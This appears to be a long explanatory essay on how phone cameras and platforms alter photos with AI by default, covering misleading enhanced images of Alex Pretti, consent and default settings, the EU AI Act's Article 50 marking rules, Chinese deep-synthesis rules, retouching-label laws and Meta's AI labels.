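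Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article in which Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School argues that existing rules mostly suffice and already let courts deter and detect forgeries. But Bellin sees a gap where non-experts testify about what an AI system concluded. Something close to this happens when a phone fills in a letter by default and its owner presents the photo as evidence. The owner doesn't know that the letter is a network's conclusion, so they can't be deterred from presenting a false one.

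### The pictures of Alex Pretti

Newsrooms often have to judge a picture within minutes. On 24 January 2026, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. Two AI-enhanced pictures of him then spread widely. In both cases somebody had evidently asked software for a clearer image, whereas a camera may alter a picture by default. But the people who received the pictures relied on them without knowing they had been enhanced, as they might with a picture that a camera had altered.

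The first was a portrait from the Department of Veterans Affairs, where Pretti worked. The available copy was a poor photograph of a photograph, and someone ran it through a generative model. According to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026), the result had broader shoulders, more tanned skin, a less pronounced nose and garbled lettering on the shirt. The cable channel MS NOW aired it, and the Daily Mail also used it. MS NOW told Snopes it hadn't known about the alteration. The podcaster Joe Rogan accused the channel of making Pretti handsome to win sympathy. Fox News reports that MS NOW later re-edited the segment and acknowledged the "AI-enhanced image" in a note.

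The second picture was an enhanced frame from a blurred video of the shooting. Trump administration officials had made the disputed claim that Pretti posed a threat. AFP's *'Misrepresent reality'* (2026) reports that the picture led some people to say he was holding a weapon, although verified footage showed a phone in his hand. PolitiFact rated as false the claim that the picture was a real photograph.

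Senator Dick Durbin displayed this picture, which showed an agent without a head, on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. His office said staff hadn't realised until afterwards that someone had edited it, so people can miss even an impossible detail when they aren't looking for one. Lead Stories (2026) also found a clearly drawn hand with a wedding band, though the video frame was too blurred to show such detail. The ring is the more troubling error because it looks plausible and could help people identify the wrong person. Fact-checkers could correct the record because several people had filmed the shooting.

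### Would anyone notice the errors?

Courts, insurers and police use ordinary phone pictures every day, yet there are few known cases of a camera's invented detail misleading them. IBTimes UK reports that US courts have so far seen few cases involving even deliberate deepfakes. This is surely partly because harmful errors are uncommon. Most photographs that matter show something large and close, such as a dented door, which the lens can resolve without help from software. Witnesses, receipts and other pictures also often confirm the important facts.

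But the number of known errors depends on how often people notice them. If $N$ is the number of pictures that people rely on, $e$ the share with an error that matters and $d$ the chance that someone notices such an error, then

$$\text{known errors} = N \times e \times d.$$

A low count of known errors can mean either that serious errors are rare or that most of them go unnoticed. In an invented example, 100,000 pictures would produce two known errors if one in 50,000 had a serious error and someone always noticed. There would also be two known errors if one picture in 1,000 had a serious error and someone noticed one in fifty of those errors, but another 98 would go undetected.

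The cases that came to light suggest that $d$ is often low, because in each one people had something to check the picture against. The Xerox plan contradicted itself, other videos contradicted the picture of Pretti, and the eclipse photographers knew that the Sun has no craters. People tend to depend most on a picture when they have nothing else, which is also when an error is least likely to be noticed.

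An opposing lawyer has more reason than most people to look for errors, but even that scrutiny doesn't always expose them. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to an indictment. Prosecutors later dropped the case, but Brinsa found no sign in the public record that a forensic examination had exposed the recordings as fake. Nobody has established that AI produced them, but they falsely incriminated someone who had every reason to object. Parking fines and insurance claims seldom get as much scrutiny as a federal prosecution.

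Testing could replace much of this guesswork, at least for text. Someone could photograph a few hundred known number plates with popular phones, at distances where the characters are barely readable, and count the plates that come out legible but wrong. If 300 such photographs from one phone contained no such errors, the phone's true error rate under those conditions would very probably be below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing no errors in 300 photographs is only $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$.

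## Consent and defaults

Testing could show how often a phone fills in the wrong characters on a distant number plate, but it wouldn't settle whether the phone should fill them in when nobody has agreed to it.

### Ways of asking

An opt-in feature stays off until someone turns it on, while an opt-out feature runs until someone turns it off. A first-use notice appears just before the feature first runs. Some notices only inform, while others make the person decide before going on, which researchers call active choice. With per-picture choice, the person decides about each photo separately. TechRepublic's *Google Simplifies Pixel 10 Pro’s 100x Zoom Branding With New Name* (2026) reports that Google renamed the phone's long zoom Pro Zoom in March 2026. This feature comes close to per-picture choice because it saves two pictures and the owner can use either.

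Knowing about a change is different from agreeing to it. Charlotte Palermino noticed that TikTok was retouching her face, but she had not agreed to it. People can also agree to a change and later be unaware of it. Someone who turned on skin smoothing in March may take the smoothed face for their own in June. Google's *Finding Wellbeing in Filters and Selfies* (2020), a guide for app designers, warns that people may forget which retouching setting is active, so it recommends an indicator both in the live view and after the picture has been taken.

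Viewers mostly need to know when an image has been altered, so that they can take the change into account. They have little claim to decide how a stranger's camera works. Knowing may not be enough for a person whose jaw the software narrows, because they may want to refuse the change.

### When one person's switch isn't enough

In *Samsung refutes 'fake' Moon shot claims*, Riley explains how Samsung's Moon enhancement works, then keeps it on, preferring the more pleasing photo. An off switch in the settings gives an informed owner like Riley enough choice.

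A phone owner's consent doesn't help other people who rely on the owner's pictures. On the forum of iNaturalist, a site where people post photographs of wild plants and animals, a user in the thread *What current smartphones do NOT mess up photos with gen AI?* reported that lizards in photos from Galaxy phones had patterns that don't appear in nature. The user hadn't established that AI drew the patterns. If it did, a photographer could be delighted with a crisp photo that is useless for identifying the species.

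The person depicted may want something different from whoever takes or publishes the photo. Koskie recounts that in 2024 Australia's Nine News published an AI-modified photo of the politician Georgie Purcell that exposed her midriff, which was covered in the original. A setting to turn off AI editing in the newsroom's software would not have helped her, because only the newsroom could have used it. Photographers may not think about the people in their pictures either. *Imago Obscura* (2025) describes a test of a privacy tool in which one participant hadn't considered the cashiers and workers in their photos until the tool pointed them out. Another welcomed the reminder that "I need their permission to share it and their face". The study was about sharing photos, but people who overlook bystanders when posting a photo are unlikely to ask them about alterations such as skin smoothing.

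Uploaders and viewers can also want different things. An artist may want to keep VHS grain, while someone watching on a large television would prefer a sharper picture. YouTube warns that if a creator disables enhancements for a channel, viewers may lose features such as Super resolution, its automatic upscaling. In some cases, a viewer's accessibility settings override the creator's choice.

Nobody could give all four parties a veto over every picture of a busy street. A photographer who dislikes a default can change it, but a passer-by can't reach the settings and is protected only by the default and the photographer's choices. Defaults therefore matter more when the software alters people's faces than when it alters scenery.

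### The argument for opt-in

The case for asking first has four premises:

1. People reasonably assume that a picture depends on the scene in the respects that matter to them.
2. Some default alterations make that assumption false without their knowing.
3. People would want to choose whether this happens.
4. Asking them costs little.

If all four hold, makers should ask before switching such alterations on.

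One objection to premise 1 is that most buyers may want better-looking pictures. Glyn Dewis' *The Smartphone AI Photography Controversy* quotes Rafal Mantiuk, a Cambridge professor: "People don't want to capture reality. They want to capture beautiful images". Koskie cites a study of 7.6 million Flickr photos in which filtered ones were more likely to get views and engagement. But people can want beautiful pictures and still assume that the detail came from the scene. A couple who want flattering light on a cathedral probably also expect its windows to be the ones they saw. The objection is stronger where beautification is customary, as in the cameras of WeChat and Douyin.

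Premise 2 is about particular additions, so it doesn't depend on a neutral setting. A camera can leave out the craters without offering an unprocessed Moon, just as the Pixel's second zoom picture leaves out the generative model's detail. The usual objection is that no neutral setting exists, so "off" is only another of the maker's renderings. Even files meant for professionals can be retouched. With its RAW option on, a Pixel 10 saves an ordinary JPEG and a second file that "isn't entirely free of retouching", according to PhoneArena's *In 2026 Samsung, Google and Apple need to do this*. VietNamNet reports much the same of Apple's equivalent, and in its view Samsung's Pro Mode currently comes closest to an honest picture.

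Premise 2 has a different weakness. It doesn't cover a narrowed jaw, because the jaw in the picture still depends on the real one. The case for asking users before altering their faces needs a further premise, that people should have a say in how their own bodies appear. Google's *More controls and transparency for your selfies* accepts this premise, stating that "you should get to choose if and when your appearance is changed".

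Most people may well agree to the enhancement and prefer not to be interrupted. But the minority who would refuse includes those with the most to lose, such as a naturalist or someone selling skin cream, and a phone maker can't identify them without asking.

Premise 4 is the weakest. Scene Optimizer, the Samsung feature that also enhances the Moon, could recognise thirty kinds of scene on the Galaxy S10, from food to waterfalls, according to Samsung's *How does the Scene Optimizer improve photos?*. Asking owners about each one separately would be absurd, and few could give a considered answer about how the camera fills in colour. People also learn to dismiss a prompt that keeps coming back, as they do with cookie banners, so their later answers would mean very little.

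A single switch for everything is simple but crude. Samsung told TechRadar that turning off Scene Optimizer "will disable automatic detail enhancements to any photos taken", so an owner who objects only to invented moon craters has to give up the other enhancements as well. Asking owners what they want is a small burden only if the maker asks two or three well-chosen questions when the owner isn't rushing to take a photo.

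### What leaving a setting alone means

A Samsung spokesperson, quoted in BusinessGhana's *Is your phone altering your memories?*, said that users "retain full control" because they can turn off AI functions. But research on defaults gives good reason to doubt that owners who leave the functions on have accepted them.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people, all comparing opt-in with opt-out. Pre-selecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, the average difference was 27 percentage points. If 40% of owners would turn a feature on themselves, about 67% might keep it if it came switched on.

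The effect varied a lot around that average. It was clearly positive in 46 datasets, not statistically significant in ten and reversed in two. It was larger for decisions about buying a product or service, a category that doesn't quite fit leaving a camera setting unchanged. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the famous early studies.

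One of those early studies shows what a default can hide. It asked people about organ donation in three ways. When donating was the default, 82% chose it. When not donating was the default, 42% did. With no default, so that everyone had to choose, 79% did. Suppose that the groups were alike and that a default never pushes anyone in the opposite direction. Then 42% would donate under either default, 18% would refuse under either, and the rest,

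$$100\% - 42\% - 18\% = 40\%,$$

would go along with whatever came pre-selected. Nearly half of the donors under opt-out (40 of 82) were there because of the default.

Most people who kept the opt-out default would also have agreed if asked, since 79% agreed under active choice, compared with 82% under opt-out. The default happened to match what people wanted. But the 82% alone couldn't have shown this, because the same figure could have come from a group in which most people who kept the default would have refused if asked.

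Jachimowicz and colleagues describe three reasons why people stay with a default. They may take it as a recommendation (endorsement), treat it as the normal state of things (endowment), or avoid the effort of changing it (ease). A phone owner could leave Moon enhancement on for any of these reasons without having a view on whether the phone should invent craters. Defaults had larger effects in studies where endorsement or endowment seemed to play a part. Ease made no significant difference, but it hardly varied across the studies, whereas it does vary in real systems. Chile once replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. YouTube creators can reach the opt-out only on a computer, which is a much smaller obstacle of the same kind.

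Automatically retouching faces can also hurt people. Google's guide reports that it can suggest their appearance needs adjusting, and that this was one of the most common concerns in its studies across four countries. Google also says that photos can harm wellbeing when people don't know an app has applied a filter, though neither of its two publications gives figures for that effect.

Many camera owners never see a question about whether they want AI processing, unlike participants in an organ donation experiment, who are shown the choice. One person on the iNaturalist forum said that AI processing had started with a system update and added, "I didn’t realise for ages". Another relayed reports that the settings sometimes revert after people turn them off. An owner could therefore seem to consent without knowing there was anything to refuse, and even an explicit refusal might not last.

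Leaving a setting alone is decent evidence of agreement only when the owner knows what it does, can change it easily and has seen a picture with and without it. Phone makers could find out what owners want by randomly dividing new owners into thirds. One third would get a feature switched on, another would get it switched off, and the last would have to choose between two versions of one of their own photos. The last group's choices would be a much better guide to the right default than the number of people who never opened the menu.

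### What surveys say people want

Recent surveys mostly cover tools that people choose to use. PetaPixel's *Nearly 90% of Surveyed Working Photographers Are Using AI* (April 2026) reports on a survey by VSCO, which makes photo-editing software. Of the working photographers surveyed, 44% used more AI in 2025 than the year before, only 4% had never used it, and nearly half felt positive about it. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) groups creative workers by attitude, classing a quarter as "AI Champions" and a tenth as "Deliberate Skeptics". Someone in either group could object to a camera that adds detail unasked. A retoucher who uses AI every day, for example, may particularly want to start from an unretouched file.

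Skylum's *We Asked Photographers If They Want More AI. They Said No* reports that 76% of mobile users adjust or dial back an AI suggestion to keep a photo looking like their own. Skylum sells photo-editing software and surveyed its own users, who had already chosen to edit and probably care more than most people about how their photos look. Almost 85% of readers in an Android Authority poll thought the Pixel's AI zoom could at least be better, but they were judging early samples, and someone can dislike the results without wanting to be asked first.

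One survey result favours leaving features on by default. In a Samsung survey, 86% of Galaxy owners had seen something in a photo that they wished they could remove, but only 26% relied on AI editing tools, according to TechNave's *Samsung survey reveals most Galaxy owners aren't using AI photo editing*. Some of the others may distrust the tools, but some presumably don't know about them. Many people who would like a feature will miss it if it is off by default and buried in a menu, which is a reason to ask them once instead of waiting for them to find the switch.

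None of these surveys asked whether a camera or platform should add detail or change a face without the user requesting it, so any claim that most people want such changes by default, or object to them, is a guess.

### The choices people had

The table compares what people could do in the main cases. "Unaltered" here means without the change in question, because every version had some processing.

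| Case | Who could switch it off | Were they told? | Did an unaltered version survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Moon enhancement | The photographer | Through camera settings and an online explanation | No separate copy mentioned |
| Xiaomi supermoon mode, 2026 | The photographer | Some seem to have learned from the results | None reported |
| Pixel 10 Pro zoom above 30x | The photographer, by using the other picture | On a help page, and by finding two pictures | Yes |
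| TikTok jaw narrowing, 2021 | Nobody, as far as users could find | No | None reported |
| YouTube Shorts experiment, 2025 | Nobody | Only after complaints | Yes, if the creator kept the upload |
| YouTube's current enhancements | The creator, for future uploads; the viewer, for Super resolution only | On help pages, with a label for Super resolution in a menu | Yes for Super resolution |
| FaceTime Eye Contact | The caller whose eyes change | Through an entry in the settings | No, as a call normally leaves no file |

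The FaceTime caller is the only one in the table given a switch as the person whose face may be altered, and only because the caller also owns the phone. Someone who appears in a friend's TikTok video or on another person's YouTube channel has no control in any of these cases.

A switch that turns off alteration protects only later photos, so the Xiaomi owners who found it could not undo the change to the one they had just taken. A Pixel owner who keeps both versions of a picture can change their mind about it months later.

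### Corrections on, inventions off

A middle course is to set defaults by what each alteration does to the picture. Corrections stay on without a prompt, and so does reconstruction from the phone's own frames, because its detail comes from the scene. Invented detail and changes to faces are either off by default or subject to a one-time prompt.

The best time to ask for consent is just after the owner takes the first picture that the feature would change. The phone could save both versions, show them side by side and ask which kind the owner wants from then on. Google's guide supports this comparison because it notes that people spot subtle retouching more easily in still images on the same screen than in a live view. The phone would ask separately about invented detail and about faces, and it would keep the answers after software updates.

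The phone should also display the maker's reason for offering the feature. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists disclosure of intent among the characteristics that affect a default's legitimacy, and raises the concern that making a default more legitimate may make it less effective. Lost effectiveness matters little for a camera feature, because if an honest explanation leads people to turn it off, their earlier acceptance was weak consent.

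Turning enhancement on by default for an owner who doesn't want it does more harm than leaving it off for one who does. The owner who wants it gets some duller photos of the Moon until they find the setting, while the owner who doesn't may end up with years of pictures containing invented detail that they can't remove unless the phone kept another version.

Asking once would not have prevented the eclipse failure for anyone who had said yes. They would have agreed to a sharper Moon, but software that mistook the Sun for the Moon would have applied that consent to the Sun and added craters to it. Those owners needed the second version rather than another request for consent.

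The proposal also protects other people less than the owner, because once the owner agrees to retouching, the phone retouches friends and strangers too. A phone could reduce this problem by asking only about the front camera, which usually photographs the owner, and leaving faces unaltered in photos from the rear camera.

Google has already made part of this change. It used to ship phones with face retouching on but reversed that in 2020, as T3's *Google Pixel 5 does huge U-turn on this popular Pixel 4 feature* describes, so a large maker can evidently accept the plainer default. Google promised that "when it’s off, it should stay off". Yet the Pixel 10's Auto Best Take can blend faces from different moments without being asked. Under this proposal the phone would have to ask first, because the blending changes how people appear even though it isn't skin retouching.

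### Noise removal that smooths skin

Noise removal complicates consent rules because it both corrects a sensor error and changes how a face looks. A rule based on purpose would let a manufacturer avoid asking permission by calling a beauty filter noise removal. A rule covering any change to a face would require permission for every portrait taken in dim light, even if the software only removed speckles that were never on the person's skin.

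A better rule is to ask whether the smoothing brings the picture closer to the scene. Suppose that the brightness of real skin varies around its local average with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and that noise adds random variation with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The software keeps a share $g$ of the variation it sees and flattens the rest. The average squared error is then

$$E(g) = (1-g)^2\tau^2 + g^2\sigma^2.$$

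The first term is real texture lost, and the second is noise left in. The error is smallest when

$$g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose skin varies by $\tau = 2$ brightness levels and the software keeps only a fifth of that variation ($g = 0.2$). In dim light ($\sigma = 4$), this smoothing cuts the error from 16 in the unaltered picture to 3.2, the lowest possible with this method. In good light ($\sigma = 1$), the same smoothing raises the error from 1 to 2.6. The best setting there would keep four fifths of the variation.

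The same smoothing that corrects noise in a photo taken in a dim restaurant can beautify a face on a sunny beach. Under the proposal, smoothing could stay on by default in the restaurant, but on the beach the phone would need permission to apply more than the light requires. A laboratory could check whether the smoothing is a correction by photographing the same face with the phone and a much better camera at several light levels, then comparing the phone's errors with noise removal on and off.

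The iPhone XS would probably have failed such a check, whatever Apple intended, because its software sometimes started from a blurred frame when a sharper one was available. YouTube's enhancement needs a broader check. PetaPixel reports that skin in the processed Shorts could look smoother or more textured. Removing noise can't add texture, so permission for noise removal alone wouldn't have covered what some creators saw.

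Low average error doesn't guarantee that every detail someone cares about will survive. A faint scar can vanish from the restaurant photo even when the smoothing is set to the right strength. Turning noise removal off might not make the scar visible, because it would then be hard to tell from the speckle.

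## Disclosure: labels, notices and the law

Asking a phone's owner for permission to alter a photo does not inform a stranger who later receives it. The stranger can take the alteration into account only if somebody discloses it, and different forms of disclosure reach different people.

A label is a notice that a person can see or hear without special tools, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a post. It reaches everyone who looks at the picture, as long as it stays attached. A machine-readable mark is a watermark or metadata that software can detect but a viewer normally can't see, so it informs only those who check for it, such as platforms and fact-checkers. A product notice, such as Samsung's support page on Moon photos, explains what a device does in general. It informs the owner at best, and it doesn't show whether the phone changed a particular picture.

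An alteration disclosed to a phone's owner can still be silent for someone who receives the picture. Suppose the owner has read the support page and the phone marks every picture its zoom model has changed. The owner sends one of these pictures to an insurer through an app that strips metadata. The insurer's clerk has never seen the support page, has no mark to check and sees no label.

### What the EU requires

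Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a provider must add a machine-readable mark to images and video that its AI system generates or manipulates, and must make available a way to detect the mark. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, as a phone maker does. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, as a newspaper or advertising agency might, and must disclose when it has used AI to make a deep fake. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the deployer can't rely on the provider's mark and must add a label that people can perceive without tools. Content can count as a deep fake regardless of intent, so a default setting could in principle produce one.

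Private individuals don't have to label anything under the Act, even if they post a deep fake on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional and must label. Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content aren't deployers, but the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act lists prominent markings among the measures that very large platforms may take against systemic risks.

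These rules may not require anyone to tell viewers that an ordinary photo has been altered. If a phone reshapes a face in a holiday picture, the phone's maker has to add an invisible mark at most. The phone's owner doesn't have to tell viewers because they are a private individual, and the platform doesn't have to because it only passes the picture on.

Even a professional may have no duty to disclose an AI alteration they don't know about. Charlotte Palermino, who discovered that TikTok was retouching her face by default, sells beauty products and so presumably posts as a professional. But the European Commission describes authority over an AI system as responsibility for the decision to use it and for how it is used. Palermino had made no such decision, so it is unclear whether someone in her position would be a deployer before noticing the retouching.

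Article 50 doesn't require general notices about products, but consumer law might. EU traders have to describe the main characteristics of what they sell, and the Commission notes that AI can be an essential characteristic of an AI-driven service, such as a subscription chatbot or a virtual coach. It is unclear whether a court would take the same view of a phone's generative zoom.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, ten days before the solar eclipse. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Xiaomi 17 Ultra was on sale before August, so even if photos that show craters on the Sun require a mark, Xiaomi didn't yet have to add one on the day of the eclipse.

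Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible for AI systems built into very large platforms such as YouTube. Anyone affected can complain to the authorities.

The December deadline passed only days ago, so the Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 are the best indication of how authorities will read the law. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. Law-firm notes from May 2026 are a poor substitute because they describe an earlier draft with different examples.

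### Where ordinary editing ends

Two exceptions to the marking duty matter for cameras and screens. A provider doesn't have to mark output if the AI performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or if it doesn't "substantially alter the input data" the deployer supplied or its semantics (the meaning of the content).

The European Commission counts any AI alteration of existing content as manipulation, even if the result isn't wholly artificial, so a real photograph with one invented part can qualify. It treats augmented reality as video because augmented reality is a sequence of images over time. It excludes frames that a computer merely renders and recordings of the physical world that AI has neither generated nor manipulated, so a plain sensor recording would need no mark.

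A lighter rule applies to some AI built into physical products. For example, less robust metadata can be enough for a car's navigation system if the output mainly gives instructions and is kept inside the car by technical measures. A phone maker could hardly use this rule, since people take photos to share them.

The Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating new content. Editing goes further when it materially changes the content in a way that affects its meaning, style or intent. These are some of the examples:

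| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Reducing noise, if the meaning stays the same | Replacing a face or substantially modifying it |
| Sharpening for clarity | Altering the shape of a body or the colour of skin |
| Removing red-eye, or spots caused by dust on the sensor | Adding, removing or replacing objects or people so that the meaning changes |
| Rescaling a video | Making composites that change how people or events appear |
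| Filling in pixels for clarity or to fit a different frame shape | Changing light or colour so far that the meaning changes |

Whether an alteration needs to be marked depends mostly on how it changes the meaning of the image, whereas the line between reconstruction and invention depends on where the detail came from. Invented brickwork on a distant wall may not need a mark, but a slimmed waist does, even though the software invented almost nothing. Meaning also varies with the viewer, since an altered pattern on a lizard matters to a naturalist but to hardly anyone else.

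### Applying the rules to cameras and screens

An ordinary Moon photo with added texture probably needs no mark, because it still shows the Moon, only more clearly. Meding and Sorge argued in 2024 that such a photo is not in itself a deep fake. It is closer to how people perceive the Moon than an unaltered photo is, and nobody expects the Moon's appearance to change.

They had two reservations. Viewers might assume that the phone had shown everything else in the frame as sharply as the Moon, and so mistake a blurred surface for a smooth one. The software might also take another object for the Moon, as it did during the eclipse. The exceptions shouldn't cover a picture of the Sun with craters, because it isn't a clearer picture of the Sun. But software that has classified the Sun as the Moon can't single out that picture for marking, so the maker would have to mark everything the enhancer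 changes to be sure of complying.

A narrowed jaw is harder to classify. The European Commission requires a mark for "substantial facial modification" and for altering "the body shape", but it doesn't say that a change to the body must be substantial. Read literally, slimming a waist by a few pixels needs a mark, but narrowing a jaw by the same amount may not, because the Commission doesn't specify how much facial change is substantial. In its discussion of deep fakes, it also lists "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" among changes that may be too minor to count. Smoothing skin is probably cosmetic, but a filter that lightens skin, as researchers found TikTok's Bold Glamour does, would need a mark.

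The processing that YouTube applied to Shorts in 2025 would mostly be exempt, since noise reduction, sharpening and rescaling are on the Commission's list. YouTube could probably repeat the experiment without telling anyone and still comply with Article 50. It chose and carried out the processing, so it couldn't claim merely to pass on other people's videos, but that wouldn't matter if the processing is exempt. Mr. Bravo, the artist whose VHS grain disappeared, would have one of the better counterarguments, because editing that materially changes the style of a work goes beyond standard editing, and the grain was a large part of his style.

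The guidelines are ambiguous about generative zoom. They exempt filling in pixels for clarity, but standard editing doesn't involve generating new content, and a diffusion model at 100 times zoom generates a lot of it. A sharpened church is probably exempt under the second exception, since it is still the same church. If the zoom turns an 8 on a number plate into a B, the picture identifies a different car, which is surely a change of meaning. Google avoids having to decide which pictures are exempt by recording the use of generative AI in the Content Credentials of every enhanced zoom photo.

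Live overlays are covered in principle. The Commission allows an exemption for content that a device generates in real time and nobody records, stores or passes on, but only if marking isn't technically feasible and the people exposed know that AI generated or manipulated what they see. A message at the start of a session would be enough to inform them, and a headset could show it to the wearer. In a video call, however, the other caller is the one exposed to an altered face. If FaceTime's Eye Contact feature counted as substantial facial modification, Apple would have to mark the video or, if that wasn't feasible, inform the other caller.

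Eye Contact may well be too subtle to count, and so might the altered smiles in the speed-dating experiment. Nobody consciously noticed those smiles, but they still affected how attracted people felt to each other, so the size of a change can be a poor guide to its importance.

Visible labels are most likely to matter when a business publishes the picture. The Commission counts an AI-generated product image in an advertisement as a deep fake if it misleads people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use. A skin-cream company that used AI to smooth the skin in its advertisements would struggle to defend the edit as a cosmetic adjustment. The Commission also warns that substantial AI edits to background details in a news photograph can affect how authentic it seems, although it says removing a passer-by may be a minor edit in other settings.

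### How far the guidelines answer the critics

Meding and Sorge objected that the Act defined neither "assistive function" nor "standard editing". They tested the terms on Google's Best Take, which swaps faces between frames of a group photo. It might count as standard editing, since nothing in the Act limits editing to a single image and cameras have long merged several frames for panoramas and high-contrast scenes. But Best Take deliberately targets facial expressions, and Google markets it as a special feature. Someone might stop smiling within a few seconds because the rest of the group is laughing at their expense, and the software could put the smile back. Meding and Sorge concluded that the feature could produce deep fakes that the exception doesn't cover.

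The guidelines largely support them, since composites that change how people or events appear need a mark. A group photo with a smile taken from another shot would need one, but a panorama that leaves everyone as they were would not. However, the Commission doesn't name Best Take, and a company could still argue that a smile from two seconds earlier doesn't substantially change the photo.

Their second criticism concerned the words "substantially alter the input data". One way to measure how much a picture has changed is the root mean square difference,

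$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-x_i')^2},$$

where $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are the values of pixel $i$ before and after, and $N$ is the number of values. Changing 1% of them by 50 brightness levels gives $\sqrt{0.01 \times 50^2} = 5$. So does changing all of them by 5 levels, which hardly anyone would notice. Meding and Sorge made two edits to the same photograph, one adding a pistol and the other slightly changing the brightness around a hand. Both scored 1.83.

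The exception joins data and meaning with the word "or". A company could therefore argue that adding a small pistol barely alters the data and so needs no mark, even if it changes the meaning. Meding and Sorge recommended deleting the part about data. The European Commission can't delete it, but it treats an alteration as substantial if the AI has significantly manipulated either the data or the meaning. This sensible reading would cover the pistol, though a court could still prefer the literal wording.

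It doesn't settle what counts as a camera's input data. The user of an editing program supplies a finished photo, which is easy to compare with the result, but a photographer supplies only a scene. Every photo a camera takes is heavily altered compared with the raw sensor readings, while many enhanced photos differ very little from the image just before the generative step.

The most important disagreement is about whether viewers must be able to see the mark. Under Article 50, people must also get the required information clearly, at the latest when they first encounter the content. Meding and Sorge inferred that providers would in practice need some visible marking, because a mark that only software can read would be deceptive. The European Commission instead counts the first encounter with marked content as the moment when someone opens a detection tool to verify a picture.

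The Commission's reading fits the Act's separate treatment of marks and labels, and it spares the public a notice on every edited picture. But people who don't suspect an alteration never open the tool to check for a mark. The Commission also rejects notices that are easy to miss, such as those in a manual or under layers of menus, and an invisible mark is even easier to miss. Marks on silently altered images therefore help investigators and platforms much more than ordinary viewers.

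### Chinese rules on altered faces

China regulates face editing more directly. Its provisions on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover face manipulation and image enhancement. A provider must add a conspicuous label when its service generates or edits faces in a way that significantly changes a person's identifying features and could mislead the public. It must also prompt users to inform the person whose face they are editing and get that person's separate consent, whereas Article 50 gives the person depicted no role.

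A further regulation took effect in September 2025. According to *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026), it requires both visible labels and metadata on all AI-generated content, and penalizes removing labels or marking human-made content as AI.

It is unclear how much default beautification these rules cover. Smoother skin and a slightly narrower jaw rarely make a person unrecognisable, and face-recognition software could still identify people after eight popular Instagram filters. If regulators take "identifying features" to mean the features that make someone recognisable, a beautified face may not need the visible label. The consent rule also assumes that the user decides to edit someone's face. When the camera does so by default, the user may not know to ask for consent.

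### What happened when countries labelled retouched bodies

Several countries required labels on retouched images of bodies before generative AI. *Changing the course of comorbid eating disorders and depression* describes a 2012 Israeli law that bans models with a body mass index below 18.5 and requires labels on retouched pictures. Since October 2017, France has required the words "photographie retouchée" on commercial photographs in which software has made a model's body thinner or larger. In July 2022, Norway began requiring a standard label on advertisements, including paid posts by influencers, that alter the shape, size or skin of a body.

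Norway's rule comes closest to covering default beautification because it includes skin. But laws written for deliberate retouching work less well when a phone smooths skin automatically, because an influencer could publish an altered advertisement without knowing that it needed a label.

Legislators hoped that labels would stop people from comparing themselves with bodies that don't exist. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers found no sign that such labels protect body image. A plausible reason is that viewers who read the label still see the thin body and may compare themselves with it anyway.

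More specific wording could make matters worse. In *Reality check*, Bury, Tiggemann and Slater (2013) tracked the eyes of 60 women looking at fashion advertisements with no label, a general label or one that named the altered body parts. The women noticed the labels. Overall, attention to particular body parts was about the same in all three groups, but the recordings suggested that reading a specific label directed the women's attention to the part it named. A label that mentions thighs would therefore not help someone trying not to dwell on thin thighs, but a label that drew an insurer's attention to altered characters on a number plate would be very useful.

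Education is the usual alternative. *Altered Images* (2016) cites a meta-analysis in which the school programmes that improved body image included lessons on how media can manipulate pictures, but the effects were small and didn't always last.

A label can correct a false belief, such as the belief that a cream removed someone's wrinkles, without making anyone feel better about their own face. The laws are meant to improve how people feel about their looks, which is harder, and the experiments mostly measured that. Their results therefore don't show that disclosure is useless.

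### Meta's "Made with AI" label

In May 2024, Meta began labeling pictures across its platforms "Made with AI". It relied partly on industry-standard signals that editing software adds to files when someone uses an AI tool. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports that using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger the label. A photographer who removed a speck of dust could therefore get the same label as someone who generated a whole scene.

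In July 2024 Meta changed the wording of its label to "AI info". Meta explains in the Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* that the new label was meant to cover content edited with AI as well as content made with it. But according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024), Meta didn't change which pictures received the label, so photographers still had reason to complain.

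Meta then separated the two groups. By April 2026, a Meta help page stated that posts with signals of AI modification would carry the label in a menu, not on the post itself. This spares photographers who removed a speck from a visible label, but it also hides the disclosure for a real photo with invented letters or a reshaped face. The signal, as Meta used it, did not distinguish trivial edits from serious ones, so Meta could only label both or neither.

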